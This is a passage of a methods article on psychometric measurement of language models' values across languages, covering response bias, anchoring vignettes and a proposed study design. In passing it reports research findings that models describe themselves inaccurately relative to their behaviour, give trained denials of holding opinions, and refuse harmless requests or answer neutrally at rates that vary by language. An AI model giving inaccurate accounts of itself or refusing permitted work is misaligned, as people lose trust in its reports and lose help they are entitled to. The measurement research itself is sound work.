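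Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether item response models carry over from one language to another. They gave 250 maths problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and 400 knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 language models. They then fitted item response models separately in each language and compared how the languages ranked the questions. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement on difficulty was 0.54 for maths and between 0.51 and 0.66 for knowledge, depending on the subject. Agreement on how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones was much lower, at 0.19 for maths and between 0.13 and 0.32 for knowledge.

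Dhar and colleagues also tested each question for differential item functioning (DIF) against its English version. They used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. On average, 48% of the remaining maths problems and 32% of the remaining knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier in translation, after allowing for the general difference between the languages. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Among all the questions with DIF, the shift in difficulty changed the probability of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. They conclude that the problem lies in particular questions rather than in whole languages, so researchers could retranslate or remove those questions.

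This is good evidence that a test can change in translation even when the answers are numbers. The study did not include questions about values, so the effect on those is less clear. Difficulty was more stable in science and medicine (0.65) than in the other subjects (0.56), which suggests that difficulty changes more in translation when questions are tied more closely to culture.

The choice of anchors would also matter more. If translation into Swahili made every question harder, the anchors would get harder too, so the effect would go undetected and the models would seem less able in Swahili. Describing them that way may be acceptable for a knowledge test. In a survey of values, however, a shift in all the questions could be the difference in scale use that the researcher wants to separate from a difference in values.

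### Finding a population among language models

Factor analysis and item response theory use patterns in how respondents differ, such as whether people who accept divorce more than others also accept abortion more. A researcher who studies only one model needs a source of such differences.

Asking the model the same questions many times does not help much. Wightman and colleagues asked ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions it answered, and five of the ten models did so for more than half. DeepSeek V4 varied most, giving identical answers to only 15%. Even that variation may be useless for finding unequal scales, because if each question is asked in a new conversation, the seventh answer about divorce has no connection with the seventh answer about abortion, and any correlation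 between them is due to chance.

A panel of different models provides real variation, but it has to be large. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. They mention about 50 models as the usual minimum. Dhar and colleagues had twice as many, but only by using open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Many open models also derive from the same few originals, so a hundred of them may provide much less independent information than a hundred people. A panel also shows whether a question works the same way across languages for models in general, and that result may not hold for the particular model a researcher wants to study.

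The researcher could instead tell one model to answer in the roles of many different people. The loadings would describe how opinions go together in the population the model simulates. They would be worth comparing with human data, but they would be weak evidence about the answers the model gives without a role. Vignettes and Aldrich-McKelvey scaling are more practical for comparing one model's own answers in two languages, because their common standard comes from the things the model rates.

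| Method | What it assumes | Data needed | What it corrects or detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Respondents rate themselves and invented people by the same standard, and all see the same level in each vignette | Self-assessments, plus vignette ratings from everyone (recode) or a subsample (threshold model) | Corrects differences in the use of answer categories, including a shift of the whole scale |
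| Aldrich-McKelvey scaling | Each party has one true position, and respondents distort all positions, including their own, by the same shift and stretch | Self-placements and placements of at least three parties, some of them shared between the groups | Corrects each respondent's shift and stretch |
| Multi-group factor analysis | One underlying level affects the answers to all the questions | Several questions on the same value and many varied respondents in each group | Detects questions with unequal loadings or intercepts, but not a shift shared by all questions |
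| Alignment method | Most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across groups | The same as for factor analysis, usually with many groups | Corrects group averages for a minority of questions that work differently |
| Item-level DIF tests | The anchor questions have no DIF | Many questions and many varied respondents in each group | Detects individual questions that work differently, so that researchers can rewrite or drop them |

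## How language models use answer scales

Anchoring vignettes are worth running on a language model only if the model tends to use answer categories in particular ways. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models favour one end of a scale, cluster their answers in part of it, or read its numbers in the wrong direction. Some of these tendencies change with the language of the question, and those matter most when comparing a model's values between languages.

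### Reverse-keyed questions

Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question's content. For example, a model that strongly agrees with "I worry about things" may be describing an anxious character, or it may favour high numbers. Researchers can distinguish the two by adding a reverse-keyed item, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait, such as "I keep my cool" for anxiety. An anxious respondent agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while one who favours high numbers agrees with both.

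Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation. Respondent i's answer to item j is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + error,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ the respondent's level of the trait and bᵢ the respondent's bias. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias moves every answer in the same direction, as the shift a did in the simplified vignette model. Ignoring error, a respondent's average answers are

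- θ + b on forward-keyed items
- 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed items.

For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 (m = 3), a model with low anxiety (θ = 2) and a bias of +1 averages 3 on the forward-keyed items and 5 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these averages is −1, which puts the trait one point below the midpoint, at 2. Half their sum is 4, one point above the midpoint, so the bias is +1. The forward-keyed items alone would put the model's anxiety at 3, the midpoint, while the reverse-keyed items alone, scored as 6 minus the answer, would put it at 1, the lowest possible score.

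By the same reasoning, the correlation between the forward and reverse averages within a group of respondents shows whether they differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages rise and fall together. The covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough items for random error to average out, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation.

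### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. Each item came in a new conversation, with the wording that people had seen. The correlations between forward and reverse averages were:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
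| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Negation doesn't explain the result either, since dropping reverse-keyed items containing a "not" hardly changed it. A general tendency to agree cannot be the cause, because some models leaned high and others low.

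These percentages describe differences between models and don't mean that four-fifths of any one answer is bias. If all 56 models had the same personality, bias would account for all of the variation between them, however small it was. The percentages also don't show whether a model's bias changes with the language.

The bias is smaller in stronger models. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, it declined only weakly with model size, and not statistically significantly for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also averaged the size of the bias over 14 personality and risk scales, which gave 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open models. Even leading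 models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

The full study covered 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks. Some of the risk measures were choices between gambles, where the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. Researchers usually call a scale reliable if the answers to its items are correlated. In the models, this depended almost entirely on the keying. The more evenly a scale mixed forward and reverse items, the less consistent the answers were, with a correlation across instruments of −0.95, against −0.41 in people. The models looked highly reliable on scales with hardly any reverse-keyed items, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced ones.

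None of the instruments measured values or political opinions. The bias was larger for risk than for personality, so it is hard to predict how large it would be on a question about divorce or democracy. But the warning about reliability applies to any set of questions on which agreeing always moves the score in the same direction.

One possible explanation is that human personality tests ask about things a model doesn't have, such as a liking for parties. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. These included 240 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed. The 100 statements he kept formed five highly consistent scales, partly because he chose statements that correlated with each other. The scores had an average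 correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the same models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Correcting for scale use can make a model's answers comparable, but it doesn't make them evidence of what the model will do.

### Scales without words

Some wrong answers come from the way the researcher presents the scale. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 European Social Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 30 countries. The prompts were in English and described each respondent with details such as country, age and education. For most questions the prompts gave the scale only as a range of digits, such as 1-5, while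 the human respondents had seen a card with labels.

For each question, Wang compared the simulated country averages with the real ones. In the main run with Qwen, the simulated averages ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. Ten of those 11 were among the 13 reverse-coded questions, on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about. (Reverse coding differs from reverse keying, which concerns the content of the statement rather than the order of the numbers.) The worst result was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where 1 stands for the strongest agreement. The correlation between simulated and real averages was −0.82, as would happen if the model had the countries' relative tolerance right but treated 5 as "agree".

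To test this explanation, Wang ran 22 of the questions with and without the country's name in the prompt, and with and without words at the ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reverse-coded ones. When the scale had words at its ends, naming the country improved the ranking on both kinds of question, including 8 of the 10 reverse-coded questions in the main analysis. The gap between the name's effects on the two kinds of question fell from 0.39 to −0.03 (in transformed correlations), a change of 0.42 with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.79. Llama gave a similar result.

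This is strong evidence that the format caused most of the reversals, because the model, respondents and questions stayed the same. Larger models may work out the direction of an unlabelled scale more often, but Wang did not test this. But labels don't remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in some conditions, and the link between keying and consistency remained in every condition.

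### Answers in a narrow range

Models also tend to use less of the scale than people do. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work as those employees. Within a single questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for the employees' answers. In pilot runs, several models kept choosing the middle category unless the prompt told them not to adjust their answers to look good. Wang found that answers also varied less between simulated people from the same country, only about 60% as much as between real respondents.

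A model's answers can have a narrow spread for reasons other than how it uses the scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as singing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did.

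But within a society, the same models spread their estimates across the scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey did. They used the ends of the scale, and moving to a scale from 0 to 100 changed little. The models also only weakly identified which societies were more permissive about a given scenario, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They seem to have lacked information about how societies differ, or failed to use it. Stretching the scale would not supply that information.

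### The same questions in other languages

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, put 777 questions from 21 psychological scales to six models in eight languages. They measured how far the scores in each language differed from the English scores, as a percentage of the maximum score. In 43 of the 112 subcategories, they found differences of 5% to 20.2%, or about a quarter of a point to one point on a question with a maximum of 5. The largest difference was in Arabic, on how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Scores for the emotional side of perfectionism were about 9% higher in Japanese and Chinese than in English, while optimism scores were 6.4% lower in Japanese.

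The smaller deviations are not much larger than the effect of rewording a prompt. When Xie and colleagues added a short role-playing instruction in English, scores moved up by 3.3% or down by 2.1% on average. The larger deviations need another explanation, but the study isn't enough to identify it. A tendency to choose higher numbers in Arabic could raise the score for God's love, and so could a translation that changed the question, or Arabic texts that mention God more often. A general shift towards high or low numbers probably doesn't explain the Japanese results, because some scores rose and others fell. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the sizes of the deviations may also be out of date.

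Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made a similar comparison with newer models and identical profiles. The models' answers to the same item differed by an average of 0.26 points between Lithuanian and English. This difference also mixes differences in scale use with differences in content.

Asking each question in two opposite wordings better separates a model's judgement from its bias towards "yes" or "no". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on up to 105 moral stories in six languages. One wording might ask whether what someone did was wrong, and the other whether it was right. Let p be the share of answers that call the act wrong under the first wording (by answering "yes"), and q the share under the second (by answering "no"). The model's judgement is then (p + q)/2, and its bias is (p − q)/2, which is negative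 if the model favours "no".

Suppose a model judges 60% of acts wrong in both English and Korean, but a bias against answering yes lowers its rate of yes answers by 5 percentage points in English and 20 in Korean. When asked whether the acts were wrong, it answers yes 55% of the time in English and 40% in Korean, so it appears more lenient in Korean. When asked whether they were right, it answers no 65% of the time in English and 80% in Korean, so it appears stricter in Korean. Averaging the yes rate from the first question with the no rate from the second gives 60% in both languages.

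In Huang and colleagues' data, every model favoured "no" in every language on plain questions, with an average bias of −0.11. An earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), tested older models on legal texts and found a consistent preference for "no" in English but no clear pattern in German or Polish. In Huang and colleagues' data, the combination of model and language accounted for 56% of the variation in the size of the bias, so a researcher has to measure it separately for each model in each language.

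Yes-or-no answers are harder to interpret when the question is negative. After "Do you not agree?", a "yes" can mean "I agree" or "that's right, I don't". Languages have different conventions for this, and models don't follow them uniformly. When asked the Japanese equivalent of "Do you not oppose?", three of the models mostly used "yes" to mean that they opposed the act, and three others mostly used it to mean that they did not. Across all models and languages, when the opening word was read on the assumption that "yes" affirms the term in the question (such as "oppose"), that reading disagreed with the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% for plain ones. Counting "yes" answers to negative questions would therefore often have recorded the opposite of the model's judgement.

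### Separating the language from the society

When a researcher asks about each society in its own language, the language and the society change together. Eriksson and colleagues separated the two for Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey by asking about all four societies in each society's language. The table gives the spread of the estimates between societies as a fraction of the spread in the survey, after removing variation that did not repeat between two runs. The middle column averages the four versions that each used one local language to ask about all the societies.

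| | All in English | All in one local language | Each in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

For GPT-5.4, using each society's own language doubled the differences between societies, which brought them closer to their real size. The whole increase disappeared when all four societies shared a language, so it came from differences between the languages. A study that used only the last column would have attributed it to the societies. For Claude Opus 4.6, more than half of the increase remained in a shared language, so the language seems to have led this model to separate the societies more.

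Larger differences would still be an improvement if they were more accurate. If prompting GPT-5.4 in Turkish drew on better information about Turkish norms, its estimates should have followed the surveyed differences more closely. Its estimates did improve slightly, as did Gemini's, but neither improvement was larger than its standard error. The other two models did not improve. With only four societies and 28 scenarios, the test could have missed a modest gain.

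Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a simpler check, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between the two countries' survey answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

### Which biases cancel out

Suppose a model answers the same forward-keyed question in two languages. By Meyer and colleagues' equation, and ignoring error, the difference between the answers is

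x₁ − x₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

If the bias is the same in both languages, the second term is zero and only the difference in values remains. This is true even of a large bias, unless it pushes the answers to the end of the scale. If a model answers 5 in both languages, a difference in values can't be seen in its answers. If the bias is +0.2 in one language and +0.8 in the other, the answers differ by 0.6 points even when the values are identical.

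Huang and colleagues found that models choosing between two labelled statements slightly favoured the second. This preference depended mainly on the model, so it should largely cancel when comparing the same model's answers in two languages. The preference for "no" varied with the combination of model and language, so it will not cancel in the same way. After balancing the order and the wording, the researchers found that a model's judgement of a story differed by 0.10 on average between two languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models' judgements in the same language differed by 0.15.

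A narrow answer range affects comparisons between languages even when the range is the same in every language. If a model uses only half the scale in every language, the differences between languages keep their direction but shrink to half their size.

A model's bias can also vary with the country named in the prompt. Wang's simulated averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Comparing these two averages cancels the error they share but leaves an error of about one point. Comparing either average with human survey data leaves its full error, because the survey respondents do not share the model's bias.

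### What vignettes could reveal

Reverse-keyed items remove a constant shift without any vignettes, but many survey questions have no opposite version, and writing one changes the question. Vignettes work with a single question. Take the three women described earlier, whose views on divorce run from Rosa (never) through Maria (only if the husband is violent) to Ana (for any reason). If a model rated their acceptance of divorce from 1 to 10, and then its own, its habits would affect the ratings in these ways:

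| Habit | Effect on the ratings | Can vignettes correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numbers in one language | All three women get higher ratings in that language | Yes, unless the ratings reach the end of the scale |
| Answers in a narrow range | The three ratings lie close together | Yes, as long as they still differ |
| Scale taken in the wrong direction | Rosa gets a higher rating than Ana | They reveal it, but the researcher should fix the prompt |
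| Neutral answers only about the model's own opinions | The ratings look normal | No |
| A translation that changes the question | The ratings may change or stay the same | No |
| The same number for everything | All three women get the same rating | No |

A model that gives neutral answers about itself breaks response consistency, because it uses the scale differently for its own opinion than for Rosa's. Such answers may be common, since developers train models to avoid taking sides, and they may also vary with language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the language of the prompt affected how often three models agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, with newer models apparently more neutral in English and other widely used languages. A model might answer 5 for itself in English out of caution and 8 in a language where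 it is less cautious, but give Rosa, Maria and Ana the same ratings in both languages. The correction would then leave the whole difference in place.

The method also fails when a language model gives the same number to everything. The model's own answer then ties with all three vignettes and meets the conditions for codes 2, 4 and 6, so the recode only narrows its position to a range from 2 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The threshold model cannot place it more precisely, because the ratings never cross a threshold.

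The vignettes would still prevent a false conclusion. If such a model answered 5 to everything in English and 7 to everything in Korean, the survey question alone would show a two-point difference in its acceptance of divorce. With the vignettes, the researcher would see that the model also rated Rosa two points higher in Korean, and that its position relative to the three women was unknown in both languages.

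## Running anchoring vignettes on a language model

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) describes an experiment in which models rated political figures in several languages. The researchers could not tell whether "very positive" in Chinese meant the same as "very positive" in English or only "positive", so they left the scores unadjusted and ignored differences in the overall average. If the models had also rated a few invented politicians in each language, the researchers could have used those ratings to compare the scales.

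No published study appears to have run anchoring vignettes on a language model by early December 2026. The closest is *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), which cites the method. It used fixed anchor statements written by the researchers, and software scored each free-text answer by its similarity to them. The model never rated the anchor statements, so its use of the answer categories could not be inferred from them. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines the method for human respondents with experimental findings about models. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

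### Choosing the comparison and the concept

The first step is to decide what to compare, because this determines who has to rate the vignettes:

- For several models in one language, each model rates the vignettes, and the researcher needs no translation. This is the easiest comparison to try first.
- For one model in several languages, the model rates translated vignettes in each language.
- For one model under several country prompts, the model rates the vignettes in every role.
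- For a model and a national population, people in that country have to rate them too.

A researcher who wants to measure the effect of language should keep nationality out of the prompt, and one who wants to compare national roles should use a single language. To study both, the researcher can test every role in every language. Eriksson and colleagues did this with four societies, which took 16 combinations instead of four.

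The second step is to define the concept, and the researcher must either keep the survey's wording or adapt it. Keeping it preserves the link with human data. But a question such as "How important is God in your life?" presupposes a life, and a model's answer may mostly show whether its developers trained it to talk as if it had one. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. A model's position on that dimension depended partly on how readily it endorsed statements about inner experience, and partly on how socially desirable the statements were.

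The researcher can choose a question that asks for a judgement and doesn't require the model to claim feelings, such as "How justifiable is divorce?" The prompt should also ask for the model's own answer, because asking what most people would say measures the model's knowledge of public opinion.

### Writing and translating the vignettes

The three women from the divorce example can serve as vignettes. Rosa never accepts divorce, Maria accepts it only because of violence, and Ana accepts it for any reason. Three vignettes suit a five-point scale, and a ten-point scale leaves room for five vignettes.

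Interview time limits how many vignettes human respondents can rate. A model can rate dozens cheaply, so the main expense is translation. In a pretest, the researcher can have the model rate a dozen candidates and keep the ones whose ratings are closest to the model's own answer. The pretest should include rough translations, since a set that works well in English may produce ties in Korean. *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests a more efficient approach for telephone surveys, in which software picks the next vignette based on the respondent's previous ratings. That approach would need a new statistical method, and it would save too little with a model to justify developing one.

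Descriptions should be concrete and in ordinary language. Some evidence for this comes from a different technique, in which software matches free-text answers to a statement for each point on the scale. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) found that the share of correct matches was 29 percentage points higher with everyday statements about behaviour than with formal survey phrases.

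Two translators should then each translate the original independently. Survey organisations often merge the drafts into one agreed text, which is probably better than either draft. But keeping both drafts as well makes it possible to measure how much the wording affects the ratings. If a model's ratings of Maria differ by 0.4 points between two Korean translations, a difference of 0.5 points between Korean and English is weak evidence of anything other than a translation effect.

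*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check. The researchers used German, a language outside the study, to produce a second wording of 62 questions in English, Spanish and French. Within each language, a model's answers to the two wordings correlated at 0.79 to 0.97. The differences between languages mostly persisted, but the estimate for a particular model and political axis could change substantially.

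The answer labels need the same care. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important", regardless of meaning. Some answers also changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized. Translating the same label in two different ways could therefore shift a threshold, so the self-assessment and the vignettes need to use identical labels.

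### Asking the questions

The researcher can put the self-assessment and the vignettes to the model in one conversation or in separate ones. A single conversation is closer to a human interview and yields the complete, matched set of answers that the recode requires. But earlier ratings stay in the model's context, so it may space the women in the vignettes evenly along the scale or place itself in the middle.

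Separate conversations prevent this, and *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) gives another reason to use them. The study tracked four states, such as interest and focus, in the internal activity of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate its state changed the internal measurement by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the next ordinary message. Asking about the length of its previous answer changed it by as much. The study concerned feelings rather than values and did not test whether such changes carry over to later answers, but it shows that asking a question can change what is being measured.

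Separate conversations are therefore the better default. Adding a second condition that uses a single conversation takes little extra work and shows whether the choice affects the results. In that condition, the researcher should randomise the order of the vignettes and test the self-assessment both before and after them. If there are two concepts, the researcher can mix their vignettes, as King and colleagues often did.

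Names and scale direction should vary in both designs. Using the name Maria in every language makes the texts more alike, but in a Korean story it may suggest a foreigner. Local names avoid this but have their own associations. The developers' guide also mentions initials, which don't reveal sex or age. A reasonable solution is to draw several common names at random in each language and check whether the ratings depend on them.

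In half the runs, 1 can mean "never justifiable", and in the other half "always justifiable", with both ends of the scale labeled in words. The model may use the categories differently when the scale is reversed, so the researcher should recode the answers separately for each direction before averaging.

The last choice concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer, which makes a study easier to repeat. But suppose a model has a 51% chance of answering 3 and a 49% chance of answering 4 in one language, and the reverse in another. At temperature zero, the answers differ by a whole category, although the averages differ by only 0.02. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at that setting.

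Sampling a model repeatedly at a temperature above zero shows how its answers are distributed. If the model's answer probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate the average answer directly from them, as Martorell and Bianchi did with the digits from 0 to 9. Commercial providers rarely release these probabilities, so most studies of leading models must use repeated sampling.

### A worked example

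The numbers in this example are invented. In each of four languages, a model rates how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and how justifiable each of the three women in the vignettes thinks it is. The recode replaces the model's own answer with its position among the ratings for the women, from 1 (below Rosa) to 7 (above Ana).

| | Rosa | Maria | Ana | Self-assessment | Recoded answer |
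|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Language B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Language C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Language D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 |

The model's raw answers suggest that it is more accepting of divorce in B than in A, but it rates itself the same as Maria in both languages, so the difference disappears after correction. Its raw answers in A and C are both 3, but the correction reveals a difference because the model rates itself above Maria in C and the same as her in A.

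In language D, the model gives Maria, Ana and itself the same rating. The model may be level with either woman or somewhere between them, so the researcher can't rank D against the other languages. A scale with more categories might separate the two women.

The example has one answer per question, but a real study would have many. If each conversation contains a full set of answers, the researcher can recode each one separately. If the self-assessments and vignette ratings come from separate conversations, the researcher can combine every self-assessment with every set of vignette ratings. Suppose the model always rates Rosa 1 and Ana 5. It rates Maria 2 in 40% of conversations and 3 in 60%, and rates itself 3 in 70% and 4 in 30%. Its self-rating is then above Maria's in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% of combinations and equal to hers in the other 42%. These percentages describe the randomness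 of one model's answers, not the shares of a population with different opinions.

The alternative is to fit the threshold model, with language among the variables that affect both the level and the thresholds. The threshold model uses the size of the random error as its unit of measurement, so it needs some random variation in the answers. If a language model gives the same answers in every conversation, as some do for most questions, the threshold model can't produce usable estimates. The recode is therefore safer for one language model in a few languages, while the threshold model is useful when a study covers many language models and wordings.

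### What counts as a respondent

A thousand answers from one model are not a thousand respondents. Repeating a question shows how variable the model's answer to that exact prompt is, and no number of repeats shows what would happen with another wording. Didenko and colleagues recommend treating the question as the unit of analysis and cite the usual formula for the loss of information when answers come in groups. If n answers come in groups of m, and answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

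n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent answers. Take 200 answers and a correlation of 0.5 within each wording. Four wordings with 50 repeats each are worth about 8 independent answers, while 40 wordings with five repeats each are worth about 67. The researcher should therefore spend most of the budget on different wordings, names and scale directions. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

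Adding models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because models resemble each other. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 16 models predict how national populations answered 961 survey questions. They measured each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. The best model was worth 23 people, and the best combination of all 16 was worth 25. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 would have been worth 207. Combining a second model with a stronger one typically added 2.7%, about the same as the 1% to 3% gained by running one model twice.

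That experiment tested predictions about people, and models may differ more in the opinions they express as their own. Still, the researcher should choose a unit of analysis that fits the claim. For a claim about one model in Korean and English, the uncertainty comes from differences between wordings and between translations. To claim that models in general accept divorce more readily in Korean, the researcher needs to test many models, preferably from different developers, with each model counted as one observation.

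### Denials and neutral answers

Some models reply that they have no opinions or values, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a reason not to take this as the true answer. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of small open models. The standard denial was almost absent from the large body of text the models first learned from, but common in the selected example dialogues that developers used afterwards. She concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and values are a different subject from consciousness, but the same reasoning applies. If a developer trained a model to say it has no opinion on divorce, the reply is evidence about the training and doesn't establish that the model has no opinion.

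When a model declines to state a position, the researcher can count the answer as missing, insist on a number, or infer a position from the model's choices. Counting refusals as missing is the most honest treatment when they are rare. But if the model refuses in 5% of English conversations and 40% of Korean ones, the remaining answers are no longer comparable, and the refusal rates are worth reporting as a result. If the researcher insists on a number, the model may choose the middle category to mean "no comment". Offering "no position" as a separate option would help to distinguish such answers from real middle positions.

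Asking a model to choose between concrete options seems to help mainly when direct questions fail. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour and found that paired choices recovered information only where direct questions had led to denials. Explaining the whole measurement procedure to the models did not make their answers more accurate and increased denials about norm-breaking behaviour. A prompt should therefore not explain what the vignettes are for.

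Šekrst also found that the format of the conversation affected her models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question did. Without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models largely stopped describing themselves as AI assistants. A vignette study should therefore use the same format for every question and, where possible, for every model.

### Country prompts and human ratings

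Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer as a person from Turkey would, and the model answers 3 to a question about divorce. It may have predicted the category that a typical Turkish respondent would choose, in which case the 3 reflects Turkish thresholds. Or it may have estimated how accepting people in Turkey are of divorce and converted that estimate to a number using its own usual thresholds. The same belief about Turkey can produce different numbers in the two cases.

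If the model gives Rosa, Maria and Ana in the vignettes the same ratings with and without the country prompt, playing the role has not changed its thresholds. If the ratings change, it probably uses different thresholds in the role, but only ratings by people in Turkey can show whether these match theirs.

A model's answers without an assigned role aren't a neutral baseline. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society in their prompts, three of four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. The ratings were less close to Americans' actual answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 surveyed societies. A model's default thresholds may therefore be those it attributes to Americans, though the study compared ratings, not thresholds.

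Simulated people can also differ from real ones in how often they use part of the scale. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), 25.8% of real people chose one of the two lowest categories for every question about PCs, and 8.6% did so for every question about mobile devices. Among simulated people, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. The simulated people may have had higher levels of what the questions measured, or they may have needed less of it to choose a higher category. Vignettes would help to distinguish these explanations.

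To compare a model with a country's population, the researcher has to collect vignette ratings from people there. Two existing projects show that this is practical. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli gave five models the descriptions of families that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated, with the same instructions. The study was about the descriptions themselves and did not use them as anchors, but a vignette survey could use the same design. V-Dem, which measures democracy around the world, already uses vignettes as anchors. According to its *Methodology*, experts who assess different countries also rate the same hypothetical cases, and the project uses these ratings to estimate how differently the experts perceive the scale.

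A model's prediction of how people in Turkey would rate Maria could contain the same error as the answers it is meant to check, although it would be cheaper than interviews. Bang and colleagues found that in surveys such as Afrobarometer, which covered populations with little presence online, even the best model's predictions were only as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 13 to 17 respondents.

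### Testing response consistency on a model

Models may not use the categories in the same way for themselves as for the women in the vignettes. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had 41 models answer questions about distress, loss of control and personal flaws, once as themselves and once as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least inclined to report such things endorsed distress items at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. The quarter most inclined to report them hardly changed (0.54 and 0.58). The gap doesn't prove that the first group used the scale inconsistently, since a model may be right to report less distress than a person. But if training suppresses some answers only in the first person, vignettes can't correct for it.

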